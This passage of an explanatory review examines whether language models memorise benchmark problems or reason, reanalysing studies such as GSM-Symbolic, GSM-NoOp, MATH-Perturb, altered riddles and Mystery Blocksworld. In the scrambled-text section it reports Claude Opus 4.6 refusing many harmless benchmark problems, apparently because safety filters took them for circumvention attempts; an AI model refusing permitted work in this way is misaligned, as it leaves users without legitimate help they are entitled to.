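With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and generating more variants does not reduce it. When Ivanova's team tested each model separately, only four of the 25 showed a statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and one Mistral model did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better. Their test treated the two sets of questions as unrelated, although every variant shares a template with one of the originals.

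Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes the shared templates into account. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a mixed model, a regression that includes a separate term for each template:

log[P/(1 − P)] = a + b·V + uₜ.

P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and uₜ represents how easy template t is for the language model. If b is clearly below zero, variants are harder for that model than originals from the same template. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the researchers refitted the equation up to 2,000 times on random samples of the templates.

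Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. After correction for 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. As with the AIME comparison, the fact that nearly all the models scored lower is weak evidence of contamination, because they all answered the same questions.

The new results also cast doubt on some of the original ones:

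| Model | Drop in the 2024 study | Drop in the 2026 re-run | p-value in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.95 |
| Phi-2 | 11.6 points | 20.3 points | < 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 11.5 points | 8.5 points | 0.025 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 points | 7.6 points | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.7 points | 2.4 points | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | −13.6 points | 7.6 points | 0.026 |

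The 2024 study lists the same variant score, 74.6%, for Llama 3 8B and its chat version, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions. It also lists the same variant score, 25.6%, for both versions of Gemma 7B. The researchers may have entered one version's results twice in each case. If so, two of the four significant differences that Ivanova's team found come from an error in the table. Those two differences involve the models whose results changed most in the re-run.

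To test for the effect of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to the regression. For each question, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives γ = 5.1, while the version with 60, 50, 40 and 300 gives γ = 7.6. The variants had larger numbers overall, and once the regression included γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This does not establish that number size caused those four drops, because adding a second variable that differs between originals and variants also makes the estimate of b less certain, and number size had no significant effect of its own for one of the four models.

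Phi-2 provides more direct evidence. Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short Python program for each problem and then ran the program, so the models no longer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's score rose from 60% to only 63% on the originals but from 39.7% to 66.6% on the variants, which eliminated its 20-point drop.

Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that Phi-2 is poor at arithmetic with larger numbers and that its reasoning is largely intact. But arithmetic errors seem to have lowered its score by 27 points on the variants and only three on the originals, a big difference for a modest increase in number size. Phi-2 may also have remembered some of the original calculations or answers, which would no longer help once a computer does the calculating. It was one of the models with a clear gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores.

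For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, learned patterns were the only explanation Długosz and colleagues found. Both models did significantly worse on the variants when prompted with the original eight solved examples, but not when the researchers reworded the solutions or asked for code. Rewording the solutions had a large effect of its own on Llama 3 8B, lowering its score on the original questions from 55% to 21%, partly because the model often gave no answer. Its score fell far less when the names and numbers changed.

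The re-run left out OpenAI's models and any model released after the first study. Singh and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, in 14 configurations. On average, the models scored 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original questions, and the drop was significant in seven configurations. It ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 points for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. On paraphrases that kept the original numbers, the average drop was 1.2 points, and it was not significant in any configuration. Larger numbers and faulty questions could account for much of the remaining drop on GSM-Symbolic.

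### Adding an irrelevant clause

The largest drops in the 2024 study came from GSM-NoOp, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

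GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Chance can't explain drops this large, which Ivanova's team found significant for every model. Larger numbers in the questions can't explain them either, because the ordinary variants use the same templates.

The result fits pattern memorisation well. School problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a model could learn to use every number in a problem and to treat a word like "smaller" as a cue for subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, before each question. These examples show exactly which steps to take, yet most of the models in the main comparison did not improve beyond normal variation. But some weaker models improved a great deal.

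A model might also use the extra number for a sensible reason. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader could suppose that the small kiwis don't count. A replication in March 2026 tested this possibility. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 add clauses meant to be irrelevant to 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether each clause was truly irrelevant or whether a reasonable solver might take it into account. GPT-5.5 classed only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant.

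On the full set, the replication found almost the same drop as the 2024 study. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. The replication used the version of GPT-4o that was in use when the 2024 study came out, so later improvements in the model can't explain the difference.

The replication shows that accuracy depends heavily on which clauses a test includes, but its filter may have removed fair questions along with ambiguous ones. One rejected clause states that the items were on sale for €12 each last month. Most people would ignore last month's price if the question gave a current one. Because a language model did the filtering, the 117 remaining clauses may also be the easiest for language models to ignore.

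Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and accepted 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5 did. The two models agreed little (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the drops were indistinguishable from zero whichever model selected the clauses. The clauses were machine-written and may differ from Apple's, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

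Some of the model answers that Mirzadeh and colleagues published are more defensible than others. In one example, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now. The problem includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview cut every price by 10% and answered $261.90. This is plainly a mistake because the question is about current prices, whereas leaving out the undersized kiwis is at least understandable. Neither study gave the same questions to people, which would have shown how many of the clauses mislead careful readers.

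### New stories around the same numbers

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh and colleagues had language models rewrite GSM8K problems with new people, objects and events while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. In one original problem, Susan bakes 100 cookies for six nephews and her husband eats four. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds that four have spoiled. The answer is 16 in both. Since the numbers stay the same, larger numbers can't explain a drop in accuracy. Human reviewers checked every question in the final set.

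The reported drop depends on a filter that removes easy questions. Three reference models first attempt each rewritten question. If all three solve it, the question stays only if its similarity to the original falls within a chosen range. At the strictest setting, every question that all three solve is removed:

| Filter setting | Rewritten GSM8K questions left | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points |
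| Minimum | 498 | 2.8 points |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points |
| Maximum | 111 | 12.0 points |

Singh and colleagues use the medium setting for their main results, but their abstract highlights a drop of about 28% at the maximum setting, on rewritten questions that also include other changes. The filter removes rewritten questions that other models found easy, while the original questions don't go through the same selection, so the difficulty confound applies here too. If researchers discarded every easy question from one of two identical tests, models would do worse on that test.

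The unfiltered drop of 2.3 points is the fairest figure. It was significant in 11 of the 14 configurations, ranging from 1.1 points for Grok 3 to 4.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort lost 1.4 points, which was not significant.

Even without the filter, some rewritten questions are harder. In one version of a shopping problem, a customer has $1,100 and gets $11 in change. In another, the change is given as 1% of the money, so the model has to calculate the $11 first. The reviewers checked that each question was coherent and matched its answer, but this does not guarantee that the versions were equally difficult.

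Singh and colleagues' most direct evidence of item memorisation comes from a faulty rewrite of a question, which they rejected. In the original problem, six of 15 litres of peach drink spill, and the rest is mixed with 20 litres of grape drink. The grape drink is two-fifths water and the peach drink is four-sixths water, so the mixture contains 8 + 6 = 14 litres of water. The rewrite changed the peach drink to 60% water, so the answer should have been 13.4 litres. Llama 4 Maverick still multiplied the remaining nine litres of peach drink by 2/3 and answered 14. The fraction 2/3 appears nowhere in the rewritten question, so the model almost certainly recalled it from the original solution.

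When a model's wrong answer to a changed question matches the answer to the original, this is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower average score, because a harder question would not lead a model to a number that only the original contains. It would be useful for studies like GSM-Symbolic to count these matches, since an average score does not distinguish a recalled answer from an arithmetic slip.

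The same rewriting method gave different results on other benchmarks. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about five points on a set of questions about timetables from BIG-Bench Hard, published in 2022. Their scores changed little on LogicBench, from 2024, and rose about three points on NLR-BIRD, from late 2025. Singh and colleagues suggest that models had more opportunity to memorise the older tests.

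That would explain the pattern, but the tests also differ in subject and format, and faulty rewrites could have caused some of the loss. In Singh and colleagues' timetable example, a restaurant's happy hour starts at 2pm and dinner ends at 10pm. The question asks for the period that covers both, but the answer marked as correct is 2pm to 8pm.

### Scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible changes to the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, leaving the mathematics untouched. Some changes are mild, such as inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the words of two different problems, or write the text into a grid that must be read back and forth. The model received a description of each change and instructions to undo it before solving the problem, except for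 "not not", which needs no explanation.

Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among open models, it dropped by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, and a refusal gives no information about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions.

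The results for the other models are hard to interpret because each question combines two tasks, unscrambling the problem and solving it. If a model unscrambles a share d of the problems and solves a share s of those, its score is about d × s. A score of 18% could come from a model that unscrambles 20% of the problems and solves 90% of those, or from one that unscrambles 90% and solves 20% of those. Asking the model to write out the unscrambled problem, and scoring that separately, would distinguish these cases.

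Unscrambling the text seems to have been the main difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of the grid, but 65% when the text of the same problems ran up and down the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. A token often contains several letters, so separating the letters breaks up the units that language models normally work with. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

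Following an unscrambling rule takes steps that depend on the question's content, so in that sense it is reasoning. But a failure may show only that a model has trouble keeping track of individual letters, which has little to do with whether it can solve a mathematics problem or has memorised one. Golikov and colleagues call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test with people, who might also lose their place in a grid of several hundred characters.

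A long attempt to unscramble a problem may also interfere with solving it. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last one. All the open models did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. Its text was unchanged, so the drop did not come from an edit that disrupted recall.

High scores on scrambled problems are easier to interpret, but they don't rule out memorisation either. GPT-5.4's small drop in score shows that it doesn't depend on the familiar appearance of an AIME problem. But these problems and their answers had been public for a year or more, so the model may still recall the answer once it has recovered the original text.

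## Small edits that change the right answer

Most of the edits described so far leave the solution method unchanged, so a model that has memorised the method can still succeed. A sharper test changes a few words or numbers so that the old answer and the old method are both wrong. The kind of error then provides evidence in addition to the score, as in the peach-drink problem. A model that recalls the original problem should repeat the old answer or apply the old method, whereas occasional slips in reasoning should produce a variety of wrong answers.

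### Simple and hard edits of the same problem

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of edit directly. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from MATH's hardest level. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit makes the original method fail. The students had to change as little text as possible, and a second person checked every answer. A model that relies on item memorisation should give the old answer to both versions, while one that relies on pattern memorisation should solve the simple version and fail the hard one.

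The team tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier, without access to a calculator or code. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

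All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in ten of them the three sit together, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third, so the second must sit between the other two. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can present second, and the two neighbours can take the other places in either order, which gives 20 favourable choices and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution required all three people to sit together but ignored the order, giving 1/12. In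 20 further attempts it solved the problem half the time, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of the mistakes in those attempts to this confusion.

### Separating memory from difficulty

The hard edits were designed to make the problems harder, so they can lower a model's score even if it hasn't memorised the originals. The students raised the degrees of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large to try every case. *RIDE* (2025) also rewrote mathematics problems to make them harder, and scores across 23 models fell by an average of 22% relative to the originals, with even GPT-5 doing worse. The 16-point drop for o1-mini is therefore not a measure of memorisation.

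Of the benchmark's 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's training portion, which developers may legitimately train on, and 115 come from its test portion. MetaMath 13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits. The students edited both groups in the same way, so extra difficulty can't easily explain why its score fell only on the training problems, which MetaMath had almost certainly memorised.

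There is no such pattern for o1-mini. Its accuracy fell by 15 points between the originals and the hard edits in the training portion, and by 17 points in the test portion. These similar drops are weak evidence against item memorisation, because both portions are public and o1-mini may have trained on both. They are not evidence against pattern memorisation, because the two portions require the same methods.

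Huang and colleagues looked for memorised methods by reading the models' solutions, concentrating on hard edits that a model got wrong after solving the original or the simple version. From 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. There were 56 such failures for o1-mini, so 40% would be about 22 problems, or half of its 16-point drop. But estimates from 20 errors are very uncertain. If the team read 20 errors for each model, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

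The classification also requires judgement. Someone who has never seen the original round-table problem could overlook the order of the presenters too, and the written solution would look the same whether the model remembered the old problem or misread the new one.

The researchers also gave models the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple edits from 58% to 83%. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved, so its score stayed at 78.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution both helps and misleads. But some of those changes could be due to chance, because o1-mini doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Running the hard edits twice without the original would show how many answers change anyway.

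### The old-answer rate and its baseline

A less subjective measure is the old-answer rate, the share of a model's errors that repeat the original answer:

R = (errors that repeat the original answer) / (all errors).

On the hard edits, R was 15% for o1-mini (9 of 60 errors repeated the old answer) and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B (18 of 251). o1-mini repeated the old answer on half as many problems, but its rate was higher because it made far fewer errors of other kinds. The higher rate therefore does not mean that o1-mini relied more on memory, and studies should report the number of repeated answers as well as the rate.

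The rate also needs a baseline, which is how often a solver with no memory of the original question would give the original answer by mistake. This depends partly on the question's format. If there are four options, a third of random wrong choices will match the old answer. On a yes/no question, every error repeats the old answer, so the rate is uninformative. Even where a chance match is unlikely, as with the fraction 1/12, a solver who overlooks the edit will calculate the old answer.

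Suppose that a share q of the errors comes from memory and always repeats the old answer, and that the other errors repeat it at the baseline rate b. Then

R = q + (1 − q)b, so q = (R − b)/(1 − b).

With four options and random errors, a third of the errors would match the original problem's answer by chance, so b is 1/3. If half of a model's errors match that answer, memory caused only 25% of all its errors. To estimate b for open questions, researchers could write new pairs of problems, keep the originals private, and count how often models' wrong answers to the edited versions match the answers to the originals. This baseline would include mistakes that come from memorised routines, so a higher rate on published problems would point to memory of the particular problem.

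MATH-Perturb's simple edits allow a partial comparison with its hard ones. Across all 18 models, 4.5% of errors on the simple edits and 6.5% of errors on the hard edits repeated the old answer. The contrast is clearer for o1-mini, which repeated the old answer on none of the 279 simple edits and nine of the 279 hard ones. If o1-mini had stored the final answers, it should have repeated some of them on the simple edits too, so it more likely carried over the old conditions or the old method. Huang and colleagues also found almost no solutions copied word for word.

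But the old-answer rate misses some errors of this kind. One original problem is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the answer is 5. The hard edit changes the equation and requires only the smallest such integer, which is 10. In one attempt, o1-mini answered 10 and 13, as if the task were still to find all of them. The old-answer rate doesn't count this error because the response doesn't match the old answer of 5.

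Researchers must also check that each edit really changes the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* changed one number in school problems that its models could solve without writing out any steps. In English, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still gave the original answer to 32% of the edited problems when it had to answer immediately, and to 20% when it could write out its reasoning. But about 10% of the edits had not changed the answer, so the original answer was still correct for those problems. The model also had ten attempts at each problem, which made it more likely to produce the original answer by chance.

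### Famous puzzles made easy

Making a problem easier avoids the main weakness of the hard edits, since greater difficulty can't explain a lower score. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

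The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by either zero or three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The differences here are two, two and four. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which equals the number of yellow ones. It is then obvious that they can all become maroon, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

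The team also gave 64 of the simplified puzzles a new story with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. If models fail because the text resembles a famous puzzle, they should do better with the new story:

| Model | Famous puzzle (97) | Simplified (97) | Simplified (64) | Simplified, new story (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
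| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison scored 5 to 19 points higher with the new story. This is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. However, o3's gain amounts to only about three questions, and all nine models answered the same 64 questions. The questions may also have become clearer because language models wrote the first drafts of the new stories.

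Familiarity does not fully explain the errors either, because GPT-4o still got 48% of the new stories wrong, although the answers were meant to be obvious. The football version may resemble the chameleon puzzle closely enough to trigger the old solution, or GPT-4o may have been poor at such questions.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions to all 97 simplified puzzles. In 22 of o1's 39 wrong answers, the solution was nearly the same as the original puzzle's. The same was true of 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers. Copied solutions are stronger evidence of memorisation than copied answers, particularly for yes-or-no questions. They can also reveal memorisation behind a correct answer. On the simplified chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the original puzzle's argument about multiples of three. That argument shows only that nothing rules out a single colour,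 and o1 never described the meetings that would produce one.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, applied the same idea to newer models. In one genuine riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the lookalike, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 30 such pairs ten times each. On average, they got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the lookalikes. In 90.8% of their errors on lookalikes, they answered as if there were a trick.

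Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% of the lookalikes right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 35%, although both scored at least 96% on the genuine riddles. Different amounts of memorisation don't seem to explain the gap, because both models completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of each. Remembering a riddle evidently makes this mistake possible, but a model can remember the riddle and still answer its lookalike correctly.

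In the same study, 100 adults answered six questions each and showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the lookalikes. Since the lookalikes were not harder for people, greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the models' lower scores on them, though this doesn't prove that a model with no memory of the riddles would do equally well on both.

None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. More room to reason might have helped. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, and the reasoning model o3 got 60% right, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. But these models differ in more than their use of written reasoning. RoR-Bench, a Chinese set of altered school problems and brain-teasers, allows a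 cleaner comparison within one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% on it without extended reasoning and 25% with it.

### When ignoring the edit is reasonable

A reader who notices an odd detail in a familiar question may assume it is a misprint and answer the question the writer probably meant to ask. RoR-Bench is especially open to the objection that models may be doing the same. Yan, Xu and colleagues built it from 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025). In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the edited version they drive in opposite directions, and the answer is that they never meet. But the question still asks how many hours they need to meet, so a helpful reader might well suspect a mistake.

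On the text problems, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86% to 23% after the edits and o1's fell from 86% to 30%. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. To test the misprint explanation, Yan and colleagues assured the models that the problems were correct and told them to follow the literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the edited problems to 41%, but the average drop only shrank to 47 points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by questioning what "fair" means in a question about a fair game.

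Mistaking the edits for misprints therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most. When o1 was also given the original problem and its solution, which should make the change easier to notice, it still got only 49% of the edited problems right. Problems with no solution most resemble misprints, but they don't account for the result either. o1 scored 14% on the 32 such problems among the 158 edited text problems, and only about 34% on the rest.

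A score based only on the final answer may not distinguish a model that noticed the change from one that missed it, so checking whether the response mentions the change would be more informative. If the response points out that the cars are driving apart, and then calculates a meeting time in case the writer meant "towards each other", the model has read the question correctly. A model that calculates the time without comment may have missed the change.

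The corresponding objection for riddles is that a question worded like a riddle usually has a trick, so it is sensible to look for one. *The Riddle Riddle* allowed for this by accepting unconventional answers that fit the facts. For instance, a model could say that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. The models still did much worse on the lookalikes, while people who saw the same wording mostly answered literally. It may be reasonable to expect a trick at first, but a solver that checks the facts should stop expecting one when a plain answer works.

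Some altered puzzles have no clear answer. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' examples, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the only bridge or getting its fur wet. The answer to the classic version is that the river is frozen. Here the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald, though few people would find that obvious. The researchers rewrote 43 of their more open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers, and solvers of this one must now say whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

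Errors on edited medical cases are harder to excuse by saying the model took the edit for a misprint, because a doctor can't dismiss an inconvenient finding as a typing error. *MedEinst* (2026) tests whether models abandon a familiar diagnosis when subtle details of a case count against it. By the study's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly kept the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, and GPT-5 also combined high accuracy on ordinary cases with a strong tendency to make this error. The study attributes these errors to expectations learned from typical cases. Such expectations are often useful in medicine because common diseases are more likely, so an error may come from giving these expectations too much weight rather than from recalling a particular case.

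## The same task under changed rules

An edited question tests whether a model remembers that question or its solution. Wu and colleagues tested more broadly whether a model's skill at a whole task depends on the rules under which people usually do it. They kept the task (f in the opening section's notation), changed the rules (w) and compared the scores.

### Addition in base 9

With 27 + 62 as the input,

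f(27 + 62, base 10) = 89 and f(27 + 62, base 9) = 100.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so it too leaves 0 and carries 1. The result is 100, or 81 in base 10.

A model whose addition routine is tied to base 10 should answer 89. Only a sum with a carry can reveal such a routine, because a sum without one, such as 21 + 34 = 55, has the same answer in either base.

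### Checking that the model understood the new rules

A model might also answer 89 because it overlooked or misunderstood the instruction. To test for this, Wu and colleagues paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question that also has different answers under the two sets of rules. For addition, they asked which number comes next, since the number after 28 is 30 in base 9 rather than 29 as in base 10.

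They designed 11 tasks and tested four models from 2023. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the instructions told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
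| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Unusual key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 failed a tenth of the base-9 checks, so misunderstanding the notation could account for roughly 10 of the 60 points it lost. Misunderstanding explains even less in chess. GPT-4 passed every check on where the swapped pieces stood, but its score of 53.6% on 400 openings is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing. A low score means little when a model also fails many of the checks. An early version of Claude got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right but passed only 47.5% of the checks, so it may never have understood the notation.

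The check is not a complete safeguard, since a model may apply a rule correctly in a short question but stop applying it partway through a longer calculation.

The logic task has the smallest drop in the table, possibly because the model could undo the change. Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, for example by turning a statement about dogs into one about headphones. A model could put "dogs" back and solve the familiar version. It could also convert addition problems to a familiar form. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, a 2025 study, breaks base-8 addition into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back. In base 9, a model using this method would turn 27 and 62 into 25 and 56, add them to get 81, and convert that to 100. This method works, but it relies on base-10 addition, and the conversions add steps where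 the model can make mistakes.

### Fixed routines, difficulty and lack of practice

Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to the models' reliance on procedures that work only under the usual rules. But the changed tasks might simply be harder. For example, sums tend to have slightly more digits in base 9 than in base 10, and a musician may recall a melody in its usual key before transposing it. They concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

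However, difficulty does not easily explain some of their results. When they swapped north and south in the compass task, GPT-4 scored 71%, but when they swapped east and west, it scored 23%. Each swap reverses one axis, so the two should be equally hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first is more familiar because some plotting software has a vertical axis that runs downwards. Similarly, GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use, and 56.5% in the rarer base 11, although base 16 needs six digits beyond 0–9 and base 11 needs only one.

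These comparisons show that familiarity matters, but they don't show that GPT-4 had only a fixed routine. A person who has always added in base 10 would probably be slow in base 9 and make mistakes at first, but nobody would conclude that she can't add. Wu and colleagues expect people to manage given enough time, but they did not test anyone.

With 16 worked examples in the input, GPT-4's score on two-digit addition in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. There are more than 5,000 such sums, so the examples could not have supplied most of the answers, and the model must have had a procedure that it could adapt. Its score was still lower than in base 10, where it reached 99.9% with 16 examples.

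Even the 38.6% it scored without examples is evidence of some general skill. Guessing would almost never produce the exact sum, and the base-10 routine gives a wrong answer whenever a column reaches nine. The design does not rule out that part of the score comes from base-9 sums in the training data. Across tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

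A weaker argument for memorisation relies on how accuracy at addition falls as the numbers get longer. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. The suggested explanation is that memorised sums protect the base-10 score. But a model that makes independent errors at a constant rate per digit would also decline faster in the base where it makes more of them. Its accuracy on four digits would be the square of its accuracy on two, which is 15% in base 9, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored. In base 10 the square is 96%, so GPT-4 lost more accuracy there than a constant error rate would predict.

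### Newer models on similar tasks

No study seems to have rerun the 11 tasks on current reasoning models, but newer models still do worse on related tests when the rules change. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used problems whose rules contradict known facts to test small models trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with seven billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with three billion.

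*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed the facts in a database and asked questions that the model had to answer from its tables. Compared with the original database, GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not fall when it only had to read one cell, but it fell by 10.1 points on questions at the next level of difficulty and by 18.9 points on those that required the longest reasoning. The first result shows that the model can read and accept a false value. The larger drops suggest that it returns to familiar facts when it has to combine several values. The number of steps alone can't explain these drops, because the original database requires just as many.

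### Mystery Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks to match a goal. It can hold one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, to test whether models plan or rely on what the words suggest. "Pick up" might become "attack", and "block A is on block B" might become "A craves B". The instructions define every action, and the puzzle and its solutions stay the same.

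This is a milder change than base 9, because a model that translates the words back can solve the ordinary puzzle. It still defeated early models. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, used 300 puzzles with four blocks. The first three rows below come from the earlier study and the last two from the later one:

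| Model | Ordinary words | Disguised words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 96% | 35% |

*PlanBench* (2022), which describes the benchmark containing these puzzles, interprets GPT-4's failure as a sign of pattern matching. One follow-up supports this. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the translation from the new words to the old ones, which should have brought its score close to its 35% on ordinary puzzles, but it reached only 10%. The extra step of translating doesn't easily explain such a low score, because GPT-4 was good at translation.

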